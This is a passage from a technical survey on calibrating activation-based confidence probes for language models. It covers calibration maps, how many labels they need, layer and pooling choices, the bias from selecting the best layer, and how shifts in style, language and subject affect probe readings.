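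Averaged over the 22 combinations of model and question set, the ECE fell from 0.343 to 0.122 with temperature scaling, 0.055 with Platt scaling and 0.051 with isotonic regression. The clearest case is Gemma3-1B on the science questions, which it answered correctly 25.5 percent of the time while usually stating a high confidence, for an ECE of 0.687. By Shen's bound, no temperature could bring this below 0.245, and the best one reached 0.262. Platt scaling, which also fits an offset, reached 0.030. In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitted temperature reached Shen's limit of 100, which moves nearly every confidence to just above one half.

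A map can also worsen calibration when there is little to correct. Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence on the science questions had an ECE of 0.023 before mapping, and all three maps raised it to between 0.028 and 0.033.

Isotonic regression had the lowest average ECE, but it merged the models' stated confidence levels, reducing them from about 20 to about five on average. In the worst cases it left only one level, so every answer got the same probability, the base rate. Platt scaling kept every level distinct. In most of these combinations, though, merging levels could lose little information, because the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.47 to 0.66.

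### Building calibration into the probe

Some researchers train the probe so that its scores already work as probabilities, without a separate map. Radharapu and colleagues did this for judge models, using a squared-error loss and 4,000 training verdicts. Half of the verdicts were on whether a response was correct, and half were on which response people preferred.

On the correctness benchmarks, the probes had ECEs of 0.018 to 0.075 across six judge models, against 0.074 to 0.213 for the judges' stated confidence. The probes also did better for all six models on JudgeBench, a benchmark they had not trained on. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated in every case.

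The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was calibrated on 4,000 outcomes, while the stated confidence was not calibrated. On JudgeBench, the ECE for Llama 70B was 0.077 with the probe and 0.145 with stated confidence, but the AUROCs were almost identical at 0.581 and 0.580. For this model, then, the probe was no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and calibrating the stated confidence in the same way might have closed most of the gap in ECE. Radharapu and colleagues also told the judges to express doubts in their reasoning before the verdict, so the probe may partly pick up the judge's hedging.

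In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues slightly disturb the model's final activations and train a small classifier on how the model's response changes. On variants of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the ECE was about 55 percent lower than with the strongest earlier method, and the Brier score was 21 percent lower. The AUROC was also 6 points higher, so better scaling can't account for the whole gain.

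The ACUTE protocol of Subramani and colleagues uses a random forest instead of a weighted sum. The forest consists of 500 decision trees, each of which sorts answers into small groups by whether particular activations are above or below some value. A tree's estimate for each group is the share of training answers in it that were right, and the forest averages the trees' estimates. Its output is therefore built from frequencies, much like histogram binning with thousands of inputs. By default, ACUTE adds no further map.

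They score the results with a measure of usefulness, EURO. Suppose that a user trusts only answers with a probability above t. EURO credits 1 − t for every right answer the user trusts and t for every wrong answer the user rejects, then divides by the credit that perfect knowledge would earn:

EURO(t) = [(1 − t)·(right and trusted) + t·(wrong and rejected)] / [(1 − t)·(all right) + t·(all wrong)]

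A high t suits tasks where mistakes are serious. The average score over all values of t is 1 for perfect knowledge and 0.75 for a base-rate forecast when the model is right half the time.

Averaged over six models, forests using late-layer activations had a EURO score of 0.87 on calls to software tools. Histogram binning of the model's token probabilities scored 0.78, even though its calibration error was lower (0.02 against 0.07, on a smoothed version of ECE). When Subramani and colleagues replaced a forest's inputs with random noise, its calibration error on tool calls stayed at 0.05, but its EURO score fell from 0.873 to 0.778, almost the same as the base-rate forecaster's 0.777.

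They also tested whether post-hoc maps improve the forests, fitting the forest on 80 percent of each training set and the map on the other 20 percent. For tool calls, that meant 800 examples for the forest and 200 for the map. For five of the models, the mean calibration error of the forests on middle-layer activations fell from 0.062 to 0.028 with Platt scaling, 0.028 with beta calibration and 0.036 with isotonic regression. The EURO scores rose slightly. So a forest's output isn't automatically calibrated, and setting aside 200 labels to fit a map was worthwhile.

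On summaries of scientific papers, the maps barely changed the same five models' error, from 0.090 to between 0.087 and 0.089. Histogram binning of token probabilities, which almost always gave the training set's base rate here, had a similar error of about 0.08. This suggests that the share of acceptable summaries differed between the training and test sets. The maps could not correct for this difference because the calibration examples came from the training set.

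### How many labels a map needs

The basic limit is sampling error. If n independent answers all have a true chance p of being right, the observed share of right answers has a 95 percent margin of roughly

±1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 100 answers near 70 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21/100) = 0.09, or 9 points either way. Reducing it to 3 points takes 0.21 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 900 answers. With ten answers, the minimum bin size in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the margin is 28 points.

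These numbers apply to one bin. A histogram with ten bins needs about 9,000 labels to reach ±3 points in every bin when accuracies are near 70 percent. Platt scaling needs far fewer because every label helps to determine the same two parameters. With 200 labeled answers, each with about a 70 percent chance of being correct, the Platt curve has a margin of about 6 points at the average score and 9 points one standard deviation away. Splitting those answers evenly into ten bins would give each bin a margin of 20 points. The Platt curve's smaller margin is valid only if the true relationship between score and accuracy has the shape that Platt scaling assumes.

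The arithmetic also assumes that the answers are independent. If researchers sample m answers to each question and the outcomes for one question have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 answers made up of ten samples for each of 100 questions, and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 180.

Guaranteeing a low error rate takes even more labels. Shen also studied a system that keeps answers above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person. For each threshold, Shen used the 200 calibration questions to calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the kept answers, adjusting for having tried several thresholds. For Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, the system could keep 99.8 percent of answers with 95 percent statistical confidence that the error rate was below 20 percent. The error rate on the test questions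 was 8.1 percent, but 200 labels were not enough to establish that it was below 10 percent for this model or any other in the study.

### Can researchers do without labels?

Labels are expensive when only an expert can check the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed how to train a truth probe without any. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no, and record the activations for both. From each group of activations they subtract the group's average, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes." A linear probe then gives the two statements the scores p₊ and p₋, and training minimizes the average of

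(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither score is close to 0.

The loss doesn't tie these scores to how often statements are true, even though they look like probabilities. Two scores add up to 1 when their log-odds are equal and opposite, so multiplying both log-odds by the same number leaves the sum at 1. For example, the pairs (0.70, 0.30) and (0.93, 0.07) satisfy the first term equally well. The second term is 0.09 for the first pair and about 0.005 for the second, so training pushes scores toward 0 and 1 whether the probe picks the true statement 95 percent of the time or 60 percent. The multiplier is the slope a in Platt scaling, and it can only be estimated from known outcomes.

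The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true." Reversing the signs of w and b turns every score p into 1 − p, so (0.70, 0.30) becomes (0.30, 0.70), and both terms keep the same value. A few labels can settle the direction, but estimating the slope well takes hundreds. If a correctly oriented probe picks the true statement in 80 percent of pairs, a majority vote over five labeled pairs finds the right direction 94 percent of the time.

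The probe may also not have found truth at all, since any feature that holds for exactly one statement in each pair satisfies the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the one between "yes" and "no," but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

Knowing the model's overall accuracy from another source fixes the average of the calibrated scores, and therefore the offset b once the slope is known. It doesn't determine the slope, because even a slope of zero gives the right average by assigning every answer the base rate. Researchers need outcomes for individual answers to measure how steeply accuracy rises with the score.

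## How the choice of layer, token and probe design changes the reading

Researchers fit each calibration map to the scores of one probe, but they could have trained many other probes on the same model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that predicts real-world events. The model reads a question and some news articles, reasons step by step, and then answers. The researchers trained a probe for every combination of 36 layers, seven points in the text and three ways of combining activations across tokens, for a total of 756 probes. Each probe gives its own internal confidence for the same answer.

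### Early, middle and late layers

At the input, a token's vector depends only on the token itself. Chat prompts usually end with the same fixed tokens, so the last token's input vector is the same for every question and can't be used to predict which questions the model will get right. Each layer then adds information from earlier tokens. Subramani and colleagues note that early layers are better for detecting properties of words, and later layers for properties of whole sequences. In their tests, the usefulness score rose from 0.79 in early layers to 0.83 in late ones on multiple-choice questions, but barely changed on summaries.

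*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes probes that separate confident wrong answers from confident right ones in two 4-billion-parameter models. In both, the probes' AUROC is close to 0.5 in early layers, rises toward the middle layers and then levels off. These AUROCs come from the probes' training examples, so they are probably too high.

The best layer depends on what the probe predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness in Qwen3-1.7B works best in the middle of the network, while a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers keeps improving up to the last layer. For correctness on questions about obscure subjects, nearly every layer performs within one standard deviation of the best, so the location of the peak means little.

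The reading also depends on the method used to extract it from the activations. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) used the model's own output matrix instead of a trained probe. This matrix normally converts only the last layer's vector into scores for the next token. They asked the model to rate its answer from 0 to 9, then applied the matrix to the activations at several layers. The confidence score is the average rating, weighted by the probabilities of the ten digits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the last few layers gave the best results, as one might expect, since the output matrix is meant for the last layer. A trained probe has separate weights for each layer, so it can use information in the middle layers that the output matrix extracts poorly.

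### Before, during and after the reasoning

A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt can only estimate how often the model answers the question correctly, so it gives every answer to the same question the same score. Sarfati and colleagues tested their probes on ten answers to each of 302 questions. Probing before the reasoning began gave an AUROC of about 0.76. They report that discrimination improved as the reasoning went on, but the gain must have been small, because the probe they chose, which reads activations late in the reasoning, also had an AUROC of 0.76.

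In this task, much of the outcome may be settled by the time the model has read the prompt. The 8B model was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the articles contained the answer, and 26 to 33 percent of the time when they didn't. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67 percent of the test questions. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In mathematics, where the model must work out the answer, probe readings before and after the reasoning probably differ more.

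The positions during the reasoning were at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of its length. They are useful for research but awkward in live use, because nobody can locate them until the model finishes reasoning.

Reading just before the final answer has a different problem, because the model may already have written the answer or even its confidence. Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and the latter wrote a probability partway through its reasoning in 1,213 of 2,960 test answers (41 percent). A probe that reads those tokens may simply pick up the stated figure, so its agreement with stated confidence would not be independent evidence. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without these answers.

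### Mean, attention and covariance pooling

A probe needs a fixed number of inputs, but texts vary in length. One can use a single token, usually the last, or pool the vectors x₁, …, x_N at all N tokens. Mean pooling takes their average:

mean = (1/N) · Σᵢ xᵢ

This treats every token alike, so a few informative tokens in a long text have little effect. Attention pooling takes a weighted average instead:

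attention = Σᵢ αᵢ·xᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

The vector q has one number for each activation, and training adjusts it along with the probe's other weights. Tokens whose vectors point in the direction of q get more weight.

Covariance pooling records which features of the activations rise and fall together. It uses two sets of k trained vectors, l₁, …, l_k and r₁, …, r_k, and fills a table with k rows and k columns:

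entry (a, b) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (lₐ·xᵢ)(r_b·xᵢ)

The probe's score is then a weighted sum of the entries. Sarfati and colleagues used k = 64, which gives 4,096 entries.

For example, suppose two features have the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the two tokens of one text, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) at the two tokens of another. Each feature averages zero in both texts, so mean pooling can't distinguish the texts. Covariance pooling can, because the average product of the two features is 1 in the first text and −1 in the second.

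On the forecasting model, probes discriminated best in layers 19 to 24. Attention probes discriminated well but were persistently overconfident, while covariance probes discriminated just as well and were far better calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues trained both with the logistic loss and added no calibration map. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference in calibration, because covariance probes have many more than attention probes. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21, which had an ECE of 0.044.

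No pooling method was best for every model. The preferred probe for GLM-4.7-Flash used mean pooling at layer 28, with an AUROC of 0.768 and an ECE of 0.054, although covariance pooling at layer 26 had a higher AUROC of 0.790. The probe chosen for GLM-4.5-Air used attention pooling at layer 18, with an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.102.

### Why equal AUROCs don't give equal probabilities

If two probes rank all answers in the same order and differ only in scale, separate calibration maps can bring their probabilities together. But two probes can have the same AUROC and rank the answers differently, so the AUROC doesn't determine the probability of any particular answer. Suppose answers A and B are right and C and D are wrong. One probe ranks them A, C, B, D and another ranks them B, C, A, D. Each puts a right answer above a wrong one in three of the four possible pairs, so both have an AUROC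 of 0.75. But A comes first for one probe and third for the other, and calibration maps that preserve each probe's ranking can't remove that difference.

Choosing a model or layer by its calibration is less reliable than choosing it by its AUROC. *PRISM* (2026) compares image models for pathology by training probes on their activations. When the strength of the penalty changed, the models' AUROC rankings stayed much the same, with a mean Kendall correlation of 0.82 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). When the type of probe changed, their calibration rankings had a mean correlation of only 0.29, and −0.64 in one case.

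### The depth at which probes become informative

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether probes start to work at earlier layers for factual recall than for reasoning. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested recall (PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA) and three tested reasoning (GSM8K, and easier and harder problems from MATH). The probes predicted agreement among a model's sampled answers, not correctness, so the layers where they start to work may differ from those where accuracy becomes predictable.

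The study was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and tests were set in advance. The planned test compared five depths, from the input to the last layer, and looked for the first where the probe's AUROC was at least 0.65. Probes reached this level earlier for recall, by 13.6 percentage points of depth (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 27.3). This met the criterion, but a permutation test gave a borderline p-value of 0.052, and leaving out two GSM8K results reduced the gap to 6.1 points.

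After seeing these results, the researchers ran a follow-up at 21 depths that was not pre-registered. It required an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two consecutive depths. Of the 30 combinations of model and question set, 24 passed the validity checks. On average, probes became informative at about 7 percent of depth for recall and 28 percent for reasoning. Much of this gap came from GSM8K, where probes became informative at 30 to 60 percent of depth. Without GSM8K, the gap fell from 21 points to 13 (confidence interval 1 to 26). On the harder MATH problems, probes became informative at 5 to 15 percent of depth, almost as early as for recall.

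In nine of the 11 recall combinations, the probe became informative at 5 percent of depth, which is layer 1 or 2. The model may have already looked up the fact by then, but a simpler explanation is that some wordings go with questions the model answers consistently. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier on the question's words alone, giving rare words more weight. In nine of the 11 recall combinations, it did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on obscure PopQA questions, the word classifier had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the probe.

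Deeper layers seem to add information that the word classifier doesn't capture. At its best depth, the probe beat the word classifier in all 11 recall combinations, by an average of 0.07 AUROC. Part of this advantage comes from choosing the best of 21 depths on the same questions used to measure it, with at most 100 questions per combination. The evidence is clearer for GSM8K, where the word classifier's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.63 and the probe beat it in all four combinations at the first depth where the probe became informative.

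This baseline matters for correctness probes too. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a correctness probe seems to do well on questions from before the model's training cutoff when compared with always guessing the more common outcome. Most of that advantage disappears when the probe is compared with a classifier that uses features of the prompt. A score that only reflects the question's wording can still be well calibrated and useful, but it is weak evidence about the model's internal state because anyone could compute a similar score without the activations.

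### Comparing probe inputs and training data

Studies of probes often differ in their inputs, labels, prompts and training methods all at once, which makes it hard to tell why one did better. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input on the same answers, from five models and seven question sets. These are some of their results for linear probes:

| Probe input | AUROC | ECE |
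|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.216 |
| Average over tokens, all layers side by side | 0.809 | 0.268 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.208 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.154 |

The lookback ratio is the share of the model's attention that goes to the prompt rather than to text it has already written. Internal variance consists of just three numbers, two for how much the vectors differ between layers and one for how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Internal variance had the best calibration of all 19 inputs, despite its much lower AUROC. Giving the probe every layer separately made both calibration and AUROC worse than averaging the layers. The extra inputs probably led to overfitting, since there were only about 800 training answers per question set.

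Part of the calibration error may come from stopping training when the AUROC on validation answers no longer improved, because AUROC ignores the scale of the scores. With the step size and number of updates used, the probe's constant b could move by only about 0.025 in each pass through the data. If 80 percent of the answers are right, a probe with no other useful information needs a b of about 1.4 to output the base rate, which would take more than 50 passes. Early stopping would explain why some single-number inputs had an AUROC near 0.5 but an ECE of about 0.30, when always forecasting the base rate would give an ECE near zero. Sarfati and colleagues instead kept the version of each probe with the lowest validation loss, which does depend on scale.

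Small neural networks improved on linear probes mainly for weak inputs and generally did worse on new datasets. For strong inputs, 128 to 256 labeled answers were enough to get most of the achievable AUROC. The best input changed when the test questions were of a different type, such as multiple-choice instead of short-answer. For Qwen-3-8B, the AUROC of the lookback ratio fell to 0.55 in that case, while that of internal variance was still 0.75.

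Probes had higher AUROCs when their training labels came from a language model's judgments of correctness than when they came from word overlap with the reference answer. On science questions from SciQ, the model's judgments matched a human's 94 percent of the time, while one common overlap measure matched only 55 percent. A probe trained on the overlap labels would partly predict whether an answer repeats the reference wording.

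On multiple-choice questions, probes generally did worst when the model wrote one sentence of reasoning before its answer, and longer reasoning recovered only part of the loss. Srey and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens dilute the useful ones when the probe averages over the whole text. Averaging over only the answer's tokens helped some activation probes but made several inputs based on token probabilities much worse.

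### The bias from picking the best layer

Researchers who train a probe at every layer often report the best one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, selects the layer and pooling method with the highest cross-validated AUROC. When measurements are noisy, the highest AUROC among many probes tends to be too high, and the lowest ECE too low. Suppose the probes at 21 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and the test set has 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 21 would be about 0.84 on average. In practice, the errors are correlated because the probes use the same answers and similar activations, so the bias is smaller.

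The choice of layer is even less reliable when the sample is very small. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model on the harder MATH problems, Ghosh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 on 16 questions at the depth where the probe seemed to become informative. At the same depth, the AUROC was 0.33 on 12 other questions, and they advise treating the result as noise.

Sarfati and colleagues seem to have picked their forecasting probe using the test set. They scored the whole grid on the 3,020 test answers, gave the results as their reason for choosing covariance pooling, and reported the probe's ECE of 0.044 on the same answers. Many layers had similar AUROCs, so choosing on the test set probably had little effect on the reported AUROC. It may have lowered the reported ECE more, because calibration varied so much between pooling methods. For the two GLM models, they avoided the problem by choosing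 the layer and pooling method on 1,930 validation answers and keeping the test set for the final figures.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* follows a similar procedure. It uses the same calibration set to fit the calibration map and to choose the layer, and doesn't treat the error on that set as an estimate of how well the probe will perform. It doesn't use the test set for either step.

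### Fixing the site, averaging and reporting the spread

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, token and pooling method before looking at any results. If researchers want to study many layers, they can instead decide beforehand what pattern would count as success. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) examines whether a probe can detect that a supplied text conflicts with what the model has memorized. The AUROC is 0.98 at layer 28 but 0.53 at layer 22, so reporting only the best layer would be very misleading. To pass the test set in advance, the probe had to beat random directions in at least half of the layers. The probe failed, so the study rejects the claim that most layers carry the signal.

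Another remedy is to average over layers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports correctness-probe results averaged over all layers, which avoids the bias from picking the best layer but doesn't provide a probability for any one answer. To get one, researchers have to average the probes' outputs, and the result can depend on whether they average probabilities or log-odds. If three probes give 0.70, 0.70 and 0.9999, the average probability is 0.80, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.97 because the extreme score dominates.

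Xiao and colleagues found a much larger difference when they averaged over layers. For Llama3 8B on TriviaQA, averaging the digits' scores before converting them to probabilities gave an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.188 for the last layer alone. Averaging after the conversion gave 0.635. The model was right about 71 percent of the time, so an ECE of 0.635 suggests that its confidences were near zero. Perhaps they didn't rescale the ten digits' probabilities to add up to 1 at each layer. If so, layers that gave most of their probability to other tokens would have pulled the average toward zero, and we can learn little about averaging itself from the comparison.

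The average of several calibrated probabilities is not necessarily calibrated. Suppose half of all answers are right and two probes, relying on independent clues, both assign an answer a probability of 0.70. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49/9, or a probability of 0.84. The average, 0.70, is too low. Probes on neighboring layers share much of their information, so their average would need a smaller correction, but it should still have its own calibration map, fitted on labeled answers.

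Averaging also hides disagreement, so researchers should report the spread across equally good probes as well. Suppose that three probes have held-out Brier scores within 0.005 of one another after calibration. The model states 70 percent for an answer, and a user trusts only answers with a probability of at least 0.75:

| Probe | Probability | Stated 70 percent compared with the probe | Would the user trust the answer? |
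|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, covariance pooling | 0.55 | 15 points higher | No |
| Layer 21, mean pooling | 0.70 | Equal | No |
| Layer 24, attention pooling | 0.82 | 12 points lower | Yes |

All three probes can be perfectly calibrated and still give this answer different scores. If they are calibrated, 55 percent of the answers that the layer-18 probe scores at 0.55 are right, as are 82 percent of those that the layer-24 probe scores at 0.82. This answer belongs to both groups, but the other answers in them may differ. We can't tell from the calibration results which score is the better estimate of whether this answer is right.

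The average is 0.69, and the range is 0.55 to 0.82. The model would look overconfident here if judged by the layer-18 probe alone, and underconfident if judged by the layer-24 probe alone. The range isn't a 95 percent confidence interval, and adding probes can widen it but never narrow it. It also leaves out any error the probes share. If all three were trained on the same mislabeled answers, their probabilities could be close together and still be wrong.

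## How wording, language and subject matter change the reading

Researchers fit a probe and its calibration map on one set of questions, then use them on others. Any difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. If the writing style, language or subject changes, a score of 0.70 may correspond to a different chance that the answer is right, even though the model, probe and map haven't changed.

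### Three ways a reading can fail

Right answers may no longer tend to score higher than wrong ones. The maps described earlier preserve the ranking of the scores, so they can't correct this. Refitting a map can only move the probabilities toward the base rate.

A new writing style can also change the scale of the scores without changing their order. Suppose a Platt curve turns a weighted sum s into σ(0.5s − 0.4), so that a sum of 2.5 becomes 0.70. If the new style doubles every sum, the same answer has a sum of 5, and the curve gives it 0.89. The ranking and the AUROC don't change, and halving the slope to 0.25 corrects the error.

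Finally, the share of right answers may change while right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores. In that case, adjusting the offset of the map from scores to probabilities is enough.

With labeled answers from the new data, researchers can find out which failure they have:

| Failure | Result on new labeled answers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The order breaks | The AUROC falls | Retrain the probe on examples like the new ones, then fit a new map |
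| The scale moves | The AUROC holds, but a Platt curve fitted to the old map's log-odds has a slope other than 1, or an offset that the base rates don't explain | Fit a new map |
| Only the base rate moves | The AUROC holds, the slope is 1, and the offset equals the change in the base rate's logit | Adjust the offset |

Real shifts often combine these failures. AUROC can also drop when the probe is not at fault. If the new questions are all about equally hard for the model, even a perfect estimate of its success rate on each question can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

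### The same medical facts in four styles

Most comparisons between datasets change the style, the subject and the way people wrote the wrong answers all at once. Mishra and colleagues designed their medical benchmark to separate these. Its 500 facts come from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote them in the four styles. The researchers trained probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the test of subject matter, they trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others. These are the mean AUROCs:

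| Change from the training data | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Clinical shorthand | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Slang | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Other medical specialties | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.78 | 0.56 |

A change of style lowered the AUROC by a little under 0.10 on average, a change of specialty by 0.03, and a change of exam by 0.12 or 0.21, depending on the exam. But the style figure understates the drop, because Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each style using the test statements. When they picked it using only textbook statements, as they did for the other exams, the average drop for style was 0.16, which is larger than the 0.12 drop for MMLU.

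When Sonnet rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as clinical case descriptions like MedQA's and left the answers alone, the AUROC stayed at 0.56, so the format of the questions doesn't explain the failure on MedMCQA. When it rewrote the answers too, the AUROC rose to 0.73. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the exam writers construct wrong answers. Answer length is another possible cause. Sonnet tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten statements, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA. The probes may therefore have relied partly on length, or on something correlated with it, which would have helped them less on the original exam.

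The probes also had mixed results on 84 questions from real patients on Reddit. The AUROC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3-8B, but 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller Gemma models. Sonnet wrote the answers in this test too, but it kept the right and wrong answers about the same length.

Training on a mix of the four styles, with the same number of facts, raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.06 on average and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose.

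### What a score of 0.7 means in each style

Llama-3-8B's best cutoff ranged from 0.04 in slang to 1.00 in clinical shorthand. Half of the test statements are true, so the best cutoff for a calibrated score would be 0.5, the point where true and false are equally likely. A raw score at the best cutoff therefore corresponds to a probability of roughly 50 percent, whatever its value. A statement with a raw score of 0.7 is more likely true than false in slang and in textbook prose, where the cutoff is 0.64, but more likely false in clinical shorthand and in a patient's words, where the cutoff is 0.97.

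The accuracy and F1 scores that Mishra and colleagues report (F1 combines the share of true statements found with the share of positive calls that are correct) are enough to work out how many of the 200 statements in each style scored above 0.5:

| Style | Statements above 0.5 | Share of those that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 100 | 74% |
| Patient | 73 | 70% |
| Clinical shorthand | 149 | 56% |
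| Slang | 64 | 70% |

The facts are the same in every row. Clinical shorthand pushes the scores up and slang pushes them down, so a single map from scores to probabilities would be wrong for at least one of them. Although the best cutoffs vary widely, using them instead of 0.5 raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, probably because most scores lie near 0 or 1 and few fall between 0.5 and the best cutoff. But a fixed rule such as "trust anything above 0.7" would still accept very different shares of the same facts depending on how they were worded.

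### Probes in other languages

Translation changes the words of a problem but not the problem itself. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 mathematics problems from English into nine other languages. They sampled five answers to each problem from eight model configurations, then trained linear probes to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They kept all ten versions of each problem together in either the training data or the test data.

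Qwen3-4B was right in 72 percent of attempts in English, 61 percent in French and 15 percent in Swahili. By the base-rate formula, a score of 0.70 in English would correspond to a probability of only about 14 percent in Swahili if only the base rate differed.

On the nine other languages, Qwen3-4B's English-trained probe ranked answers almost as well as probes trained in each language, with an average AUROC of 0.729 compared with 0.758. But its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.125, four times as high as theirs (0.031). For gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning effort, the English-trained probe's ranking was also worse, with an AUROC of 0.603 compared with 0.690.

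Paganelli and colleagues tested how much a new mapping from scores to probabilities could reduce calibration error by fitting one Platt curve per model on labeled answers from all nine languages together. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered the ECE only from 0.125 to 0.099. For Qwen3.5-4B, using a probe that reads Qwen3-4B's activations, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.141. One curve can't correct much when the same score corresponds to different accuracies in different languages. A separate curve for each language could correct those differences, but they didn't try that. Instead, they trained the probe on all ten languages, with the same total of 2,100 problems, and the ECE for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.043.

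The difference matters when a system uses the scores to choose which model should answer. Always using the model with the highest average success gave correct answers in 85.9 percent of attempts. Choosing by the English-trained probes' scores gave 80.8 percent, the recalibrated scores 85.0 percent, and the mixed-language probes 86.6 percent. The system compares scores across models, so if one model's scores are too high or too low, a question can go to the wrong model even if each probe ranks questions well.

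Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested correctness probes on factual questions instead of mathematics. They trained on French and tested on five other languages, using two question sets, MKQA and an open-ended version of Global-MMLU. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, with the probe reading the last token of the answer:

| Language | MKQA accuracy | MKQA AUROC | MKQA ECE | Global-MMLU accuracy | Global-MMLU AUROC | Global-MMLU ECE |
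|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that discrimination falls as languages become less related to the training language, while calibration depends on how much the model's accuracy differs between the training and test languages. The table only partly supports this. On MKQA, the French probe separated correct from incorrect answers better in Russian than in English. On Global-MMLU, a fall in accuracy from 27 to 22 percent could change the correct probability for any score by at most about 7 points, but the ECE rose by 26 points in Russian. On MKQA, the ECE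 rose from 0.12 in French to 0.20 in Spanish even though the model was equally accurate in both, so the scale of the probe's scores must change between languages as well as the base rate.

The token position at which the probe was read also mattered. With a probe on the last token of the question, the ECE for Russian on Global-MMLU was 0.21 instead of 0.42, but the AUROC was also lower, at 0.68. Stated confidence was much worse calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.57 to 0.72 in Spanish, Russian and Japanese, but nobody had fitted stated confidence to outcomes in any language.

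### What unlabeled questions can reveal

In all these studies, the researchers could diagnose the failure because they had labeled answers in the new style or language. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examines how much can be learned without such labels. Its experiments concern stated confidence, using language models that judge another model's answers and state a score from 0 to 1 for correctness, but its mathematical results also apply to probe scores.

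No method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabeled questions alone, unless it assumes something about how scores and correctness are related there. Suppose the new questions all look alike and all get the same score. In one possible world, 25 percent of the answers are right, and in another, 75 percent are. The questions, activations and scores are identical in both worlds, so any method must give the same probability in both. That probability will be at least 25 points off in one of them. If the two rates are 0 and 100 percent instead, it will be at least 50 points off in one of them.

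If the scores on new, unlabeled questions are much higher than before, or a simple classifier can easily distinguish these questions from the old ones, the map from scores to probabilities is being used outside the conditions it was fitted for. These signs don't show how many of the answers are right.

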